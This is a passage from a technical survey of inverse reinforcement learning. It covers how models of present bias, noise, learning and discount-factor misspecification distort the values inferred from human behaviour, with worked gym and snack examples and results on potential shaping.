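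Knies and colleagues estimated κ from GPS records of real trips and found support for choice aversion. However, their model predicted routes about as well as models that attribute the same pattern to correlated shocks. Two routes that share most of their length also share most of their shocks, so having the second route adds little value, even for a driver who likes having options. The GPS records are therefore good evidence against giving full value to every additional route, but weaker evidence that drivers dislike choosing.

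### A naive planner exaggerates its later noise

Evans and colleagues' naive planner mispredicts both its later preferences and how noisy its later choices will be. It forecasts those choices from values that discounting has already reduced. Because smaller differences in value make choices noisier, it expects its later choices to be noisier than they will be.

Suppose the canteen is three steps away and k = 1. Both dishes arrive at the same time, so there is no temptation and the planner's preference between them will not reverse. On arrival, it picks the better dish with probability 0.731. But from three steps away the dishes are worth 1/4 and 0, so the naive planner expects to pick the better one with probability only 0.562. From nine steps away it expects 0.525, which is close to chance. A sophisticated planner predicts 0.731 from any distance.

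The naive planner is thus too optimistic about resisting temptation and too pessimistic about how carefully it will choose. This pessimism reduces the canteen's present value from 0.183 to 0.141, so a naive planner will avoid distant choices slightly more often than a sophisticated one, for a reason unrelated to changing preferences. An analyst inferring the planner's type could mistake this avoidance for evidence about foresight. The effect is negligible when choices are precise. At α = 20, as in the simplified example of Alice's walk to the cafe, the naive planner three steps away expects to pick the better dish with probability 0.993.

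An analyst can remove the side effect by replacing α with α(1 + kd) in the forecast of a choice d steps away. This cancels the shrinking caused by the delay to the later choice, but keeps the planner's mistaken belief about how it will weigh rewards that arrive at different times.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki find a related effect in choices that people actually make in advance. If a planner discounts exponentially and must choose today between rewards that arrive at time T, its choice probabilities depend on exp(γ^T × reward), so its choice becomes more random as T grows. The naive planner, by contrast, only imagines that its later choice will be this random, and chooses with its usual precision once the reward is near.

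### Errors that persist

The errors discussed so far have been independent, but people often repeat the same error. Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who has three walking routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. An analyst who knows the reward function and treats errors as independent would still expect B on the fifth day, because the first four days don't affect the prediction, whereas most observers would expect A.

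Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the softmax rule to entire policies instead of separate actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(α J(π))

The *Boltzmann policy distribution* gives each policy π a probability that rises with J(π), the expected total discounted reward from following it. Each person has one policy, and every action they take is evidence of which one it is. If someone walks along route A for four days, policies that favour A become more probable, so the analyst comes to expect A on the fifth. A policy's later errors reduce J(π), so a policy that leads to a situation where it often goes wrong receives less weight.

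There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a short string of random numbers into a policy. Training pushes the network to produce a wide variety of policies that earn high rewards. In a small simulated orchard, one number came to control which way the walker goes around an obstacle on the way to the apple tree, and another the way back. The analyst can then infer these numbers from a few actions.

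They tested the method on records of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The usual Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate a separate set of human games, although its only human data were the player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes. Programs that planned with the new model also cooperated better with a simulated human than programs that planned with the Boltzmann model.

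In these tests, the reward function was known. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when it has the right rewards can't be relied on to infer them. They expect their model to improve inference but leave this to future work. Better prediction may have a drawback, because an analyst who allows for habits learns less about values from repetition. In the earlier example of the student, each morning at home multiplied by 7.4 the odds that the thesis mattered little. Suppose instead that the student chooses one habit at the start, using the same softmax rule, and never reconsiders it. The first morning still multiplies the odds by 7.4, but later mornings leave them unchanged, because they only repeat a decision the analyst has already seen.

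Economists can explain the same repetition by persistent tastes. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) analyses people whose utilities change randomly but may be correlated over time. Past choices then help predict later ones because they reveal the person's current tastes. On this account, the walker takes route A because they like it, perhaps for reasons the analyst can't see, and switching to B would make them worse off, whereas on Laidlaw and Dragan's account it would make them better off.

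### Demonstrators who are still learning

Errors may also become rarer as a person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering they like thrillers. The viewer finds out how good each film was, but the analyst sees only which films the viewer watched. What the analyst can infer about the viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns.

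The planner may be a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice approaches zero. If its total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of choices, the total might be 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The analyst can learn which action is best by always guessing the one the learner took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these guesses adds at most 1 to the learner's own total loss. When there are several states, the analyst guesses the last action taken in each, and the extra loss is at most 1 per state.

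But no method can guarantee that the analyst learns how much better the best action is than the others. Suppose there are two genres and the viewer watches only thrillers. The viewer has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or if both are worth 1/2. The record is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one, and more data will not reduce the error. An analyst could recommend thrillers with confidence but couldn't say how disappointed the viewer would be with a comedy.

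The analyst can learn more from a viewer who keeps making errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also considers a learner who makes softmax choices based on its current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true ones. The analyst counts how often the learner takes each action and inverts the softmax rule:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/α) log(share of a / share of b)

Suppose α = 1 and thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies. For the first 100 films, the viewer thinks the two genres are equally good and picks each half the time. After that, the viewer knows the true values and picks thrillers 73.1 percent of the time. The analyst's estimate of the difference would typically be about 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the record.

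The paper proves that this method works whenever the learner's estimates improve fast enough. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of time, the analyst's total error grows only slightly faster, so both average errors approach zero. The guarantee is weaker when some action is very rare, because a small error in a tiny probability greatly changes its logarithm. The paper conjectures that an analyst could match the learner's choice probabilities without this dependence on rare actions. The analyst must also know α and the sum of the rewards, because choices reveal only differences between rewards.

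When actions lead to further choices, the same method recovers the value of each action in each state the learner visits often. The paper defines these values by assuming that every later choice is optimal, so the learner must find out what an action would be worth if they made no errors afterwards. Someone who learns from experience might not find this out. A diner who averaged the results of many canteen visits would value the canteen at 0.731, not 1, because the average would include visits where they picked the wrong dish. An analyst who took 0.731 as the value of the best dish would underestimate how much the diner likes it.

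These methods treat early choices as errors that later data will outweigh. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) instead uses the learner's progress as evidence. The observer sees a series of the learner's policies, with samples of behaviour from each, and looks for the reward function that best explains the changes from one policy to the next. If a viewer goes from watching thrillers half the time to watching them 60 percent of the time, the change suggests that thrillers are better, even though neither policy is optimal. The observer can draw conclusions before the learner has finished learning, but has to assume something about how the learner improves instead of how the learner chooses. If people change their habits out of boredom or imitation, the observer will mistake the change for progress towards what they value.

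## How a wrong model of the later self distorts the inferred values

Here, an analyst's inferred values are wrong if they differ from the demonstrator's reward function before any discounting for delay. In the gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. Buying a membership and exercising therefore has a total reward of 13, however steeply the demonstrator discounts the benefits.

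It is debatable whether this total also measures what is good for the person. On one view, present bias is a mistake. People who have it often pay to restrict their own later choices, and when they judge a plan far enough in advance, they nearly agree with the undiscounted total. Thirty steps before the choice, a hyperbolic planner with k = 1 favours buying and exercising if the benefits are worth more than 17.6, compared with 17 for an undiscounted planner. On the other view, the self who has reached the gym and wants to go home has real preferences too, and nothing in the person's choices shows that an earlier self should overrule them. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, points out that when we use a hyperbolic model, we must ask which period's self we care about. The paper's own model divides a person into an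 impulsive system and a deliberate one, but it gives a definite answer only if we assume that the deliberate system's utility is the person's true utility.

If the benefits are worth 30, an analyst who thinks they are worth less than 17 is mistaken on either view. The views differ on whether someone who knows the correct figure should help the person exercise.

### The gym example in reverse

Suppose the analyst knows both costs but not e, the value of the benefits, and tries to infer it from what the person does. A planner who doesn't discount the future buys and exercises if e is greater than 17, and otherwise goes home.

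For a hyperbolic planner with k = 1, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + e/3, which is positive if e is above 27. Once the planner has a membership, exercising is worth −16 + e/2, which is positive if e is above 32. A naive planner therefore buys a membership if e is above 27 but exercises only if e is above 32. A sophisticated planner foresees this and buys only if e is above 32.

| What the person does | Undiscounted | Naive | Sophisticated |
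|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home without buying | e below 17 | e below 27 | e below 32 |
| Buys, then goes home | No value of e | e from 27 to 32 | No value of e |
| Buys and exercises | e above 17 | e above 32 | e above 32 |

If a sophisticated planner with e = 30 goes home, an analyst who assumes undiscounted optimal planning infers that e is below 17, which is too low by at least 13. An analyst who gets the discounting right but assumes a naive planner infers that e is below 27, which is too low by at least 3. In this case, most of the error comes from ignoring the discounting rather than from misjudging foresight.

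A naive planner with e = 30 buys a membership and then goes home. No value of e can explain this if the analyst assumes that the person plans optimally without discounting. The analyst might conclude that buying a membership is pleasant in itself. If buying had a reward of zero or more and e were below 16, buying and going home would be the best plan. The person would then seem to like memberships and care little for exercise, and an adviser relying on this inference might recommend a second membership.

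The analyst might also attribute the behaviour to noise. With α = 1, an undiscounted planner buys and then goes home with probability 0.24 if e is 14, but with probability less than one in a million if e is 30. An analyst who initially considers these two values equally likely will, after seeing this behaviour, favour 14 by about 285,000 to 1. If the analyst also infers α, they may conclude that the person chooses almost at random, in which case the behaviour is almost no evidence about e.

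More data doesn't correct the error. With α = 1 and e = 30, a hyperbolic planner who has a membership exercises 27 percent of the time, as calculated earlier. A planner who doesn't discount would exercise that often if e − 16 were −1, so the analyst estimates that e is 15. The exercise choice always leads the analyst to estimate e/(1 + k), which is half the true value when k = 1. Purchases give a second estimate, which is 17.8 for a naive planner, who buys 68 percent of the time, and 16.5 for a sophisticated planner, who buys 39 percent of the time. More observations make each estimate more precise, but none approaches 30. The only sign of the error is that the two estimates for the same person differ slightly, which an analyst could easily overlook because they are much closer to each other than to the true value.

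The error reverses when the pleasure comes first. Suppose a snack gives x units of pleasure immediately and causes 10 units of harm one step later. An undiscounted planner eats it if x is above 10, and a hyperbolic planner with k = 1 eats it if x is above 5. If the hyperbolic planner eats the snack when x is 6, an analyst who ignores discounting infers that x is above 10. Assuming optimal undiscounted planning therefore leads the analyst to underestimate delayed benefits and overestimate immediate pleasures.

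### Donuts, kale and bad advice

Peysakhovich tested how such errors could mislead an assistant that tries to help. In the two-system model, each system has its own reward function and its own exponential discount factor. The impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while the deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. The deliberate system controls behaviour, but overruling the impulsive system takes effort. The agent therefore chooses the action a with the largest value of

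r_2(a) − ψ(r_1(a\*) − r_1(a))

where r_1 and r_2 are the impulsive and deliberate rewards, a\* is the action the impulsive system would choose, and ψ is the cost of self-control.

If both snacks are within reach, the donut is worth −1 and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the agent chooses kale only if ψ is below 2. If the agent is choosing a snack for later, both systems discount the rewards, the impulsive one more heavily. With Peysakhovich's discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the other, the agent chooses kale for the next step if ψ is below 3.3, and for two steps ahead if ψ is below 5.4. In the main experiment ψ was 5, so an agent equally far from both snacks would prefer the kale when they are two steps away and the donut when they are one step away. The model produces this preference reversal even though each system discounts exponentially.

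Peysakhovich put these agents on a grid with one donut and one kale smoothie. An agent's impulsive system was either naive, expecting to get its way from the next step onwards, or sophisticated, correctly predicting the compromises to come. Starting from the corner, both kinds of agent went around the donut to reach the kale, but the naive kind kept much farther from the donut. Peysakhovich then simulated 50 walks from starting points across the grid and fitted three models that already had the correct discount factors.

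The model that assumed a single rational planner inferred that both kinds of agent liked donuts, because agents that started close to the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this model would offer a donut to someone who would otherwise eat nothing, even though the person's deliberate system values a donut less than nothing at all. Peysakhovich argued from the inferred rewards that such help would do harm, but did not simulate the assistant. Whether the offer does harm also depends on how much each system's utility counts. If both count equally, the donut's values of 1 and −1 cancel, and the offer makes no difference.

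When the two-system model included the right kind of foresight, it correctly inferred that only the impulsive system liked donuts. With the wrong kind, the sophisticated model still ranked the snacks correctly for a naive agent, but the naive model made the same mistake as the rational one for a sophisticated agent. In this example, then, modeling the agent's conflicting preferences was not always enough to infer them correctly.

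### When a bias reveals more than good planning

An analyst who knows how someone plans can learn more about their values from poor planning than from good planning. Suppose exercise is equally likely to be worth 20, 30 or 40 to someone. An undiscounted planner buys a gym membership and exercises in all three cases, so the analyst learns nothing about the value. A naive hyperbolic planner goes home at 20, buys a membership but doesn't use it at 30, and buys one and exercises at 40, so the analyst learns the exact value. A sophisticated planner goes home at 20 and 30 and exercises at 40, so the analyst learns only whether the value is 40.

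Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some families of tasks, an observer can infer a biased planner's rewards exactly from its policy but can learn nothing about an optimal planner's rewards from its policy. They prove the same for softmax planners, which choose the better of two actions more often when their preference for it is stronger. An optimal planner always chooses the better action, so its choices don't show how strong its preference is.

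Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of biased planner, including ones that discount too steeply, plan only a few steps ahead or overestimate their chances of success. They used simulations because nobody knows real people's reward functions, and measuring them would require assumptions about people's biases. They measured the analyst's error by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the analyst gives to the true reward function. In 20 random tasks with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight biases led to better inference than optimal planning at some strengths, if the analyst knew the bias and had enough data. Many other settings made inference worse.

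They found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car merges into traffic and the analyst must identify which of four reward functions the driver has. An analyst who guesses has a log loss of 1.386. The analyst knew how far ahead the driver planned:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between the other two cars, so the analyst learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake.

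A bias that the analyst doesn't know about is much more harmful. In both the random tasks and the driving simulation, analysts who assumed ordinary softmax choice did far worse than those with the right model, and could do worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. This can happen in the gym example. Suppose e is equally likely to be 14 or 30, and a sophisticated planner without noise goes home, as it would with either value. An analyst who ignores the behaviour has a log loss of 0.69. An analyst who assumes undiscounted planning with α = 1 becomes almost certain that e is 14. Their log loss is about 12.7 if e is 30 and close to zero if it is 14, or 6.3 on average.

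In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an analyst who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. An analyst who mistook a short horizon for steep exponential discounting, or the reverse, also did better. These results are more encouraging than Peysakhovich's, but they don't cover the same mistake. Chan and colleagues' hyperbolic planner gives each state a single value, however far away the state is, and so predicts its own later choices correctly. Their simulations therefore don't include a naive hyperbolic planner, or an analyst who mistakes one for a sophisticated planner.

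### Small errors in the model

No model of a person will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the true behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an action and the probability the model gives it. For any model and any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true rewards are very different from the inferred ones.

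In Hong and colleagues' example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1 and prefers either high or low numbers. The analyst's model of the person is right except that it misses one bias: a person who strongly prefers low numbers is also attracted to a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so small that this attraction hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. But if the analyst's only observation falls inside it, the analyst concludes that the person prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to occur at exactly the actions the analyst observes.

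They also prove a positive result. Let θ stand for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Let D be the KL divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error satisfies

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ 2D/c

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens away from its best point. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. Under the analyst's model, the true parameters fit the data worse than the person's actual choice probabilities do, by D on average. No parameters can fit better than those probabilities, so the inferred parameters can improve on the true ones by at most D. If moving a distance x away from the best point worsens the fit by at least cx²/2, then x² can be at most 2D/c. The limit applies to the squared error, so a model with a hundredth of the divergence reduces the limit on the error itself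 to a tenth.

The limit may be too loose to be useful. In the gym example, the undiscounted analyst with α = 1 estimates e at 15 from how often a person with a membership exercises. The fit barely changes at high values of e, where the model gives exercise a probability close to 1. Even if the analyst knows that e is between 15 and 30, c is only about 0.0000008 and D is 9.7, so the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is within about 4,800 of the true value, while the actual error is 15.

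The condition can also fail altogether. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it does not become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues describe a simple grid where moving up is the best action if a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Sophisticated planners can break the condition too. One in Kleinberg and colleagues' network accepts a task for a low or a high reward but not for one in between.

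Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on D when the analyst misjudges an exponential discount factor. The limit is proportional to the size of the mistake, but it grows rapidly as both discount factors approach 1. Their grid experiments used five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the analyst assumed 0.98 but the person's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would limit D only to about 670, which is too high to be a useful constraint.

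The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring than these limits. In three grids, the planner could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or risk a longer route to a reward of 3. The inferred reward became less accurate as the planner's discount factor fell, but the error grew less than proportionally with D. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The analyst had to infer the pad's position, which the experimenters already knew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The analyst's estimates improved steadily as the experimenters moved its model of the players from near-optimal play towards a program that imitated them. This is useful evidence about real people, but their errors concerned physics rather than their own later choices, and the analyst had only one number to infer.

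### Wrong discount factors when the rewards are unrestricted

The problem is much harder when the analyst knows nothing about the rewards in advance. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a nearly correct discount factor can lead the analyst to infer a ranking of policies that is not close to correct. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved that an analyst with the wrong discount factor cannot be sure of inferring exactly the right ranking, but had suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking.

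Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so knowing one gives almost no information about the other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds for optimal planners, softmax planners and planners with a soft continuation, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

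Large rewards can cancel out for the demonstrator but not for someone with a slightly different discount factor. Suppose an action gives a reward of −98 now and 100 one step later. To a demonstrator with discount factor γ = 0.98, the action is worth −98 + 0.98 × 100 = 0, so the demonstrator acts as if both rewards were zero. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.99 may therefore infer that they are zero. But with γ = 0.99, the true rewards make the action worth 1, and if they were a thousand times larger, it would be worth 1,000. However close the two discount factors are, such rewards can be large enough for this difference to outweigh everything else the person cares about.

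Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about the environment. If an action subtracts 1 from the reward and has a 1 percent chance of adding 100, its average reward is zero. An analyst who believes the chance is 2 percent thinks the average is 1, and again the difference grows with the size of the rewards.

These theorems don't contradict Hong and colleagues' positive result, because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best, and they measure error by the ordinary distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. Doubling every reward produces a distant reward function that ranks policies the same way, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Under softmax choice with α = 1, someone who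 values one option 0.001 more than another chooses it 50.025 percent of the time. If the preference were reversed, they would choose it 49.975 percent of the time, and an analyst could easily confuse the two cases. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that softmax models cannot guarantee accurate values if the observed choice probabilities are even slightly off.

Their theorems describe the worst case, however, and one extreme reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. They suggest that prior knowledge of the rewards could restore some guarantees by excluding such cases. In the gym example, for instance, the analyst knows both costs. If the analyst believes that k is 0.8 when it is 1, the threshold for exercising moves only from 32 to 28.8. The analyst then infers that a sophisticated planner who goes home has e below 28.8, which is close to the truth if e is 30. The errors may also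 be fairly small in real data. In Kim, Jeong and colleagues' highway task, for example, the assumption about foresight made little difference to the inferred rewards.

Knowing the costs protects the analyst from small mistakes about discounting, but it makes mistakes about noise matter. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that misjudging how random a demonstrator's choices are amounts to rescaling the rewards. If α is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, all the inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be, but they rank policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate do not count this as an error. It becomes one when the analyst has fixed some of the rewards in advance. Suppose an undiscounted planner with a membership has e = 20 and α = 0.5. The log-odds that it exercises are 0.5 × (20 − 16) = 2. An analyst who knows that the cost is 16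 but assumes α = 1 concludes that e is 18.

These results concern exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate asked in 2024 whether similar results hold for hyperbolic discounters, and their 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting still lists misspecified discount functions as future work. The same cancellation can occur at least for a single choice. A cost of 50 now and a payment of 100 one step later are together worth nothing to a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, but 2.6 to one with k = 0.9.

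How much these distortions matter depends on what the inferred rewards are used for. Skalse and Abate note that an analyst who only wants a machine to imitate someone can use a wrong reward function as long as it leads to the right actions. But if the goal is to learn what the person values, the reward function itself has to be right.

### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

More recent work responds to this fragility in different ways. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls inference from behaviour highly brittle and builds on methods that learn the behavioural model from people whose rewards are already known. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead need the analyst to supply only an upper limit on how badly each demonstrator performs.

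For each demonstrator, the analyst states a limit, ε, on how far their total reward could fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward function under which the demonstrator's observed behaviour stays within that limit. With several demonstrators who share the same values, it keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every limit. The remaining reward functions form the *feasible reward set*. The analyst doesn't need to know why the demonstrators make mistakes, or to observe anyone who plans optimally.

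In the gym example, suppose the analyst measures the shortfall in undiscounted reward. A sophisticated planner with e = 30 goes home and misses out on 13. If the analyst sets ε at 13, they infer that e is at most 30, whereas an analyst who assumed optimal planning would infer that it is below 17. The new range includes the true value, but also every lower one. A second person with the same values but k = 0.5 would buy a membership and exercise. If the analyst sets ε at 1 for this person, e must be at least 16. Together, the two people's choices show that e is between 16 and 30.

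Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set if the analyst's limits are correct. They also prove that the set can shrink until the optimal policy is nearly the best under every remaining reward function. This happens if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes close to the optimum and their limits are small. It can also happen when every demonstrator does badly, if their behaviour covers enough of the environment to rule out the wrong reward functions.

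They tested the second possibility on grids with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the optimal policy fell short of the best possible total under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. The maximum-entropy method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them ignored any given portal. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, so that the final one knew them all, the shortfall fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

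They found a similar difference when they trained a language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each demonstrator could use only one of the five tools correctly. The new method preferred a correct solution to one with a small error 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the maximum-entropy method. A method that gave every solution the same reward would have scored 50 percent.

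These demonstrators had complementary weaknesses because each knew something the others didn't, but present bias is a weakness many people share. If a hundred sophisticated planners with k = 1 and e = 30 all go home, the feasible set is no smaller than it was after the first one did. The second person in the gym example helped only because they discounted less steeply than the first.

The method also needs correct limits. If the analyst had set ε at 5 for the sophisticated planner, the method would have inferred that e is at most 22, which excludes the true value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that analysts often won't know the right limits. They suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. Theories of planning could sometimes supply a limit instead, such as Kleinberg and colleagues' limit on the costs of a sophisticated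 planner. Naive planners have no such guarantee, so the analyst may need to know whether the person foresees their own change of mind in order to set a useful ε.

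## What stays ambiguous when the planning model is known

Several reward functions will usually fit the behaviour exactly, even if the analyst has unlimited data and knows how the demonstrator discounts, whether it foresees its changes of mind, how noisy its choices are and how the environment works. The *identified set* is all the combinations of rewards and planning parameters that would produce the observed behaviour. If the planning parameters are known, the set contains only reward functions, and more observations of the same behaviour can't shrink it. Rawat and Rust list this ambiguity among the basic problems that econometrics and machine learning share.

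### Moving rewards from one step to another

The student in the earlier example can stay at home, worth 5, or make a trip worth −1 to the library and choose there between a thesis worth 8 and videos worth 2. For a second student, home is also worth 5, but the trip is worth 5, the thesis 2 and the videos −4. Neither student discounts, so going to the library is worth 7 to both in the morning. In the afternoon, both value the thesis 6 more than the videos. They therefore behave identically, although the first values the thesis and the second mostly enjoys the trip.

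The second set of rewards moves 6 units from the afternoon to the morning. Ng, Harada and Russell described the general form of this change in 1999 and called it *potential shaping*. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with Φ = 0 once the task is over. The new reward function is:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

In the student example, γ is 1 and Φ is 6 at the library and 0 elsewhere. Entering a state adds γΦ to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ. An exponential discounter values that later loss at γΦ at the time of entry, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole plan, every potential cancels except that of the first state, which is the same for all plans starting there.

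Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity for exponential discounters with softmax choice and either an optimal or a soft continuation. If rewards can also depend on the next state, behaviour reveals only their average over the possible next states. The reward is much more ambiguous when the planner never makes errors, because any reward function with the same best actions fits its behaviour.

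Behaviour supplies too few numbers to determine every reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that with n states and m actions in each, there are nm rewards to infer. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one per state, because choices reveal how much better one action is than another but not how good it is to be in the state. For planners with a soft continuation, they prove that the analyst can pick any value V(s) for each state and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

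Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity unproblematic if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Potential shaping adds the same amount to the value of every plan from a given starting state, so it never changes which plan is better. In their 2024 paper on exponential discounters, Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

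The conclusion no longer holds if the environment or the discount factor changes. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that shaped rewards may fail in a changed environment. Suppose the student could work on the thesis at home without making the trip. The first student would do so, because 8 is more than 5, but the second would not, because 2 is less than 5. Changing the discount factor can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that if actions have any effect on what happens next, the identified set contains reward functions that rank policies in almost opposite orders under the new factor.

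An assistant can avoid the second problem by adopting the discount factor of the person it helps. This is reasonable for an exponential discounter, whose plans stay consistent over time. It is less attractive for a hyperbolic discounter, because an assistant that discounted the same way would reproduce the person's lapses.

### Shaping for naive and sophisticated planners

In their 2025 paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate extend potential shaping to any discount function D. They define it by its effect on the value of actions instead of its effect on rewards:

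Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Q and Q̃ are the values a planner assigns to its actions under the old and new rewards. The planner is naive in *naive potential shaping* and sophisticated in *sophisticated potential shaping*. Both kinds of planner choose with softmax noise now but expect no noise in their later choices.

By their Theorem 5, such rewards always exist in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. For any reward function r and potential Φ, some reward function differs from r by naive shaping with Φ, and some reward function differs from r by sophisticated shaping with Φ. By Theorem 6, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in a sophisticated planner if and only if they differ by sophisticated shaping. Theorem 7 is the same result for naive planners and naive shaping.

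Theorems 6 and 7 follow almost directly from the definitions, because softmax probabilities stay the same only when all action values in a state shift by the same amount. Theorem 5 is the more substantive result. The analyst can choose Φ freely, so each state still has one unknown number, as with exponential discounting.

The proof of Theorem 5 is also a method for finding the new rewards. It works backwards from the end of the task:

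1. In every state from which the task ends at the next step, subtract Φ(s) from the reward of each action.
2. Move back to a state whose possible next states all have their new rewards. Calculate W̃(s′), the value that the planner now gives to everything that would follow from s′, discounted from where it stands.
3. Set r̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) − E[W̃(s′)], and repeat for earlier states.

In the gym example with k = 1, suppose the analyst knows only that going home is worth 0. If Φ is 30 in the state where the benefits arrive and 0 elsewhere, the benefits fall from 30 to 0. Exercising must still be worth −1 to someone with a membership, so its immediate reward rises from −16 to −1.

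The reward for buying depends on the type of planner. Under the original rewards, the naive planner valued buying at 1 because it expected to exercise. Under the new rewards, exercising looks like a loss from the start, so the naive planner expects to go home, and buying must be worth 1 in itself. The sophisticated planner expects to go home under both sets of rewards, so it values buying at −1 in both cases.

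| Rewards | Buy | Exercise | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Same behaviour from a naive planner | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Same behaviour from a sophisticated planner | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With exponential discounting, the analyst doesn't need to work backwards, because the value of continuing from s′, seen from one step earlier, is always γ times its value on arrival. If shaping lowers the value on arrival by Φ(s′), it lowers the earlier value by γΦ(s′), and the formula for r̃ adds that amount back.

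With other discount functions, the value on arrival doesn't determine the value one step earlier. In the gym example, someone who has a membership does best by going home, which is worth 0 under both the original and the new rewards. But at the start, the naive planner values what follows the purchase at 2 under the original rewards and at 0 under the new ones. To find the new reward for buying, the analyst has to know all the later rewards and what the planner expects to do about them. This is why Skalse and Abate find that naive and sophisticated shaping have no simple formula.

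### Using the rewards with a different discount function

Theorems 8 and 9 concern an analyst who infers rewards from a planner with discount function D₁ and then uses them to plan with a different function D₂. Let f(r) be the behaviour of the first planner under reward function r, and g(r) the behaviour of the second. Skalse and Abate allow each planner to be resolute, naive or sophisticated and to have any level of noise. Both theorems conclude that for every r there is an r̃ such that

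f(r) = f(r̃), but g(r) ≠ g(r̃)

Both theorems also show that r̃ can have a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. The best action then changes in at least one state, whereas the previous result alone might mean only a slight difference in the second planner's choice probabilities.

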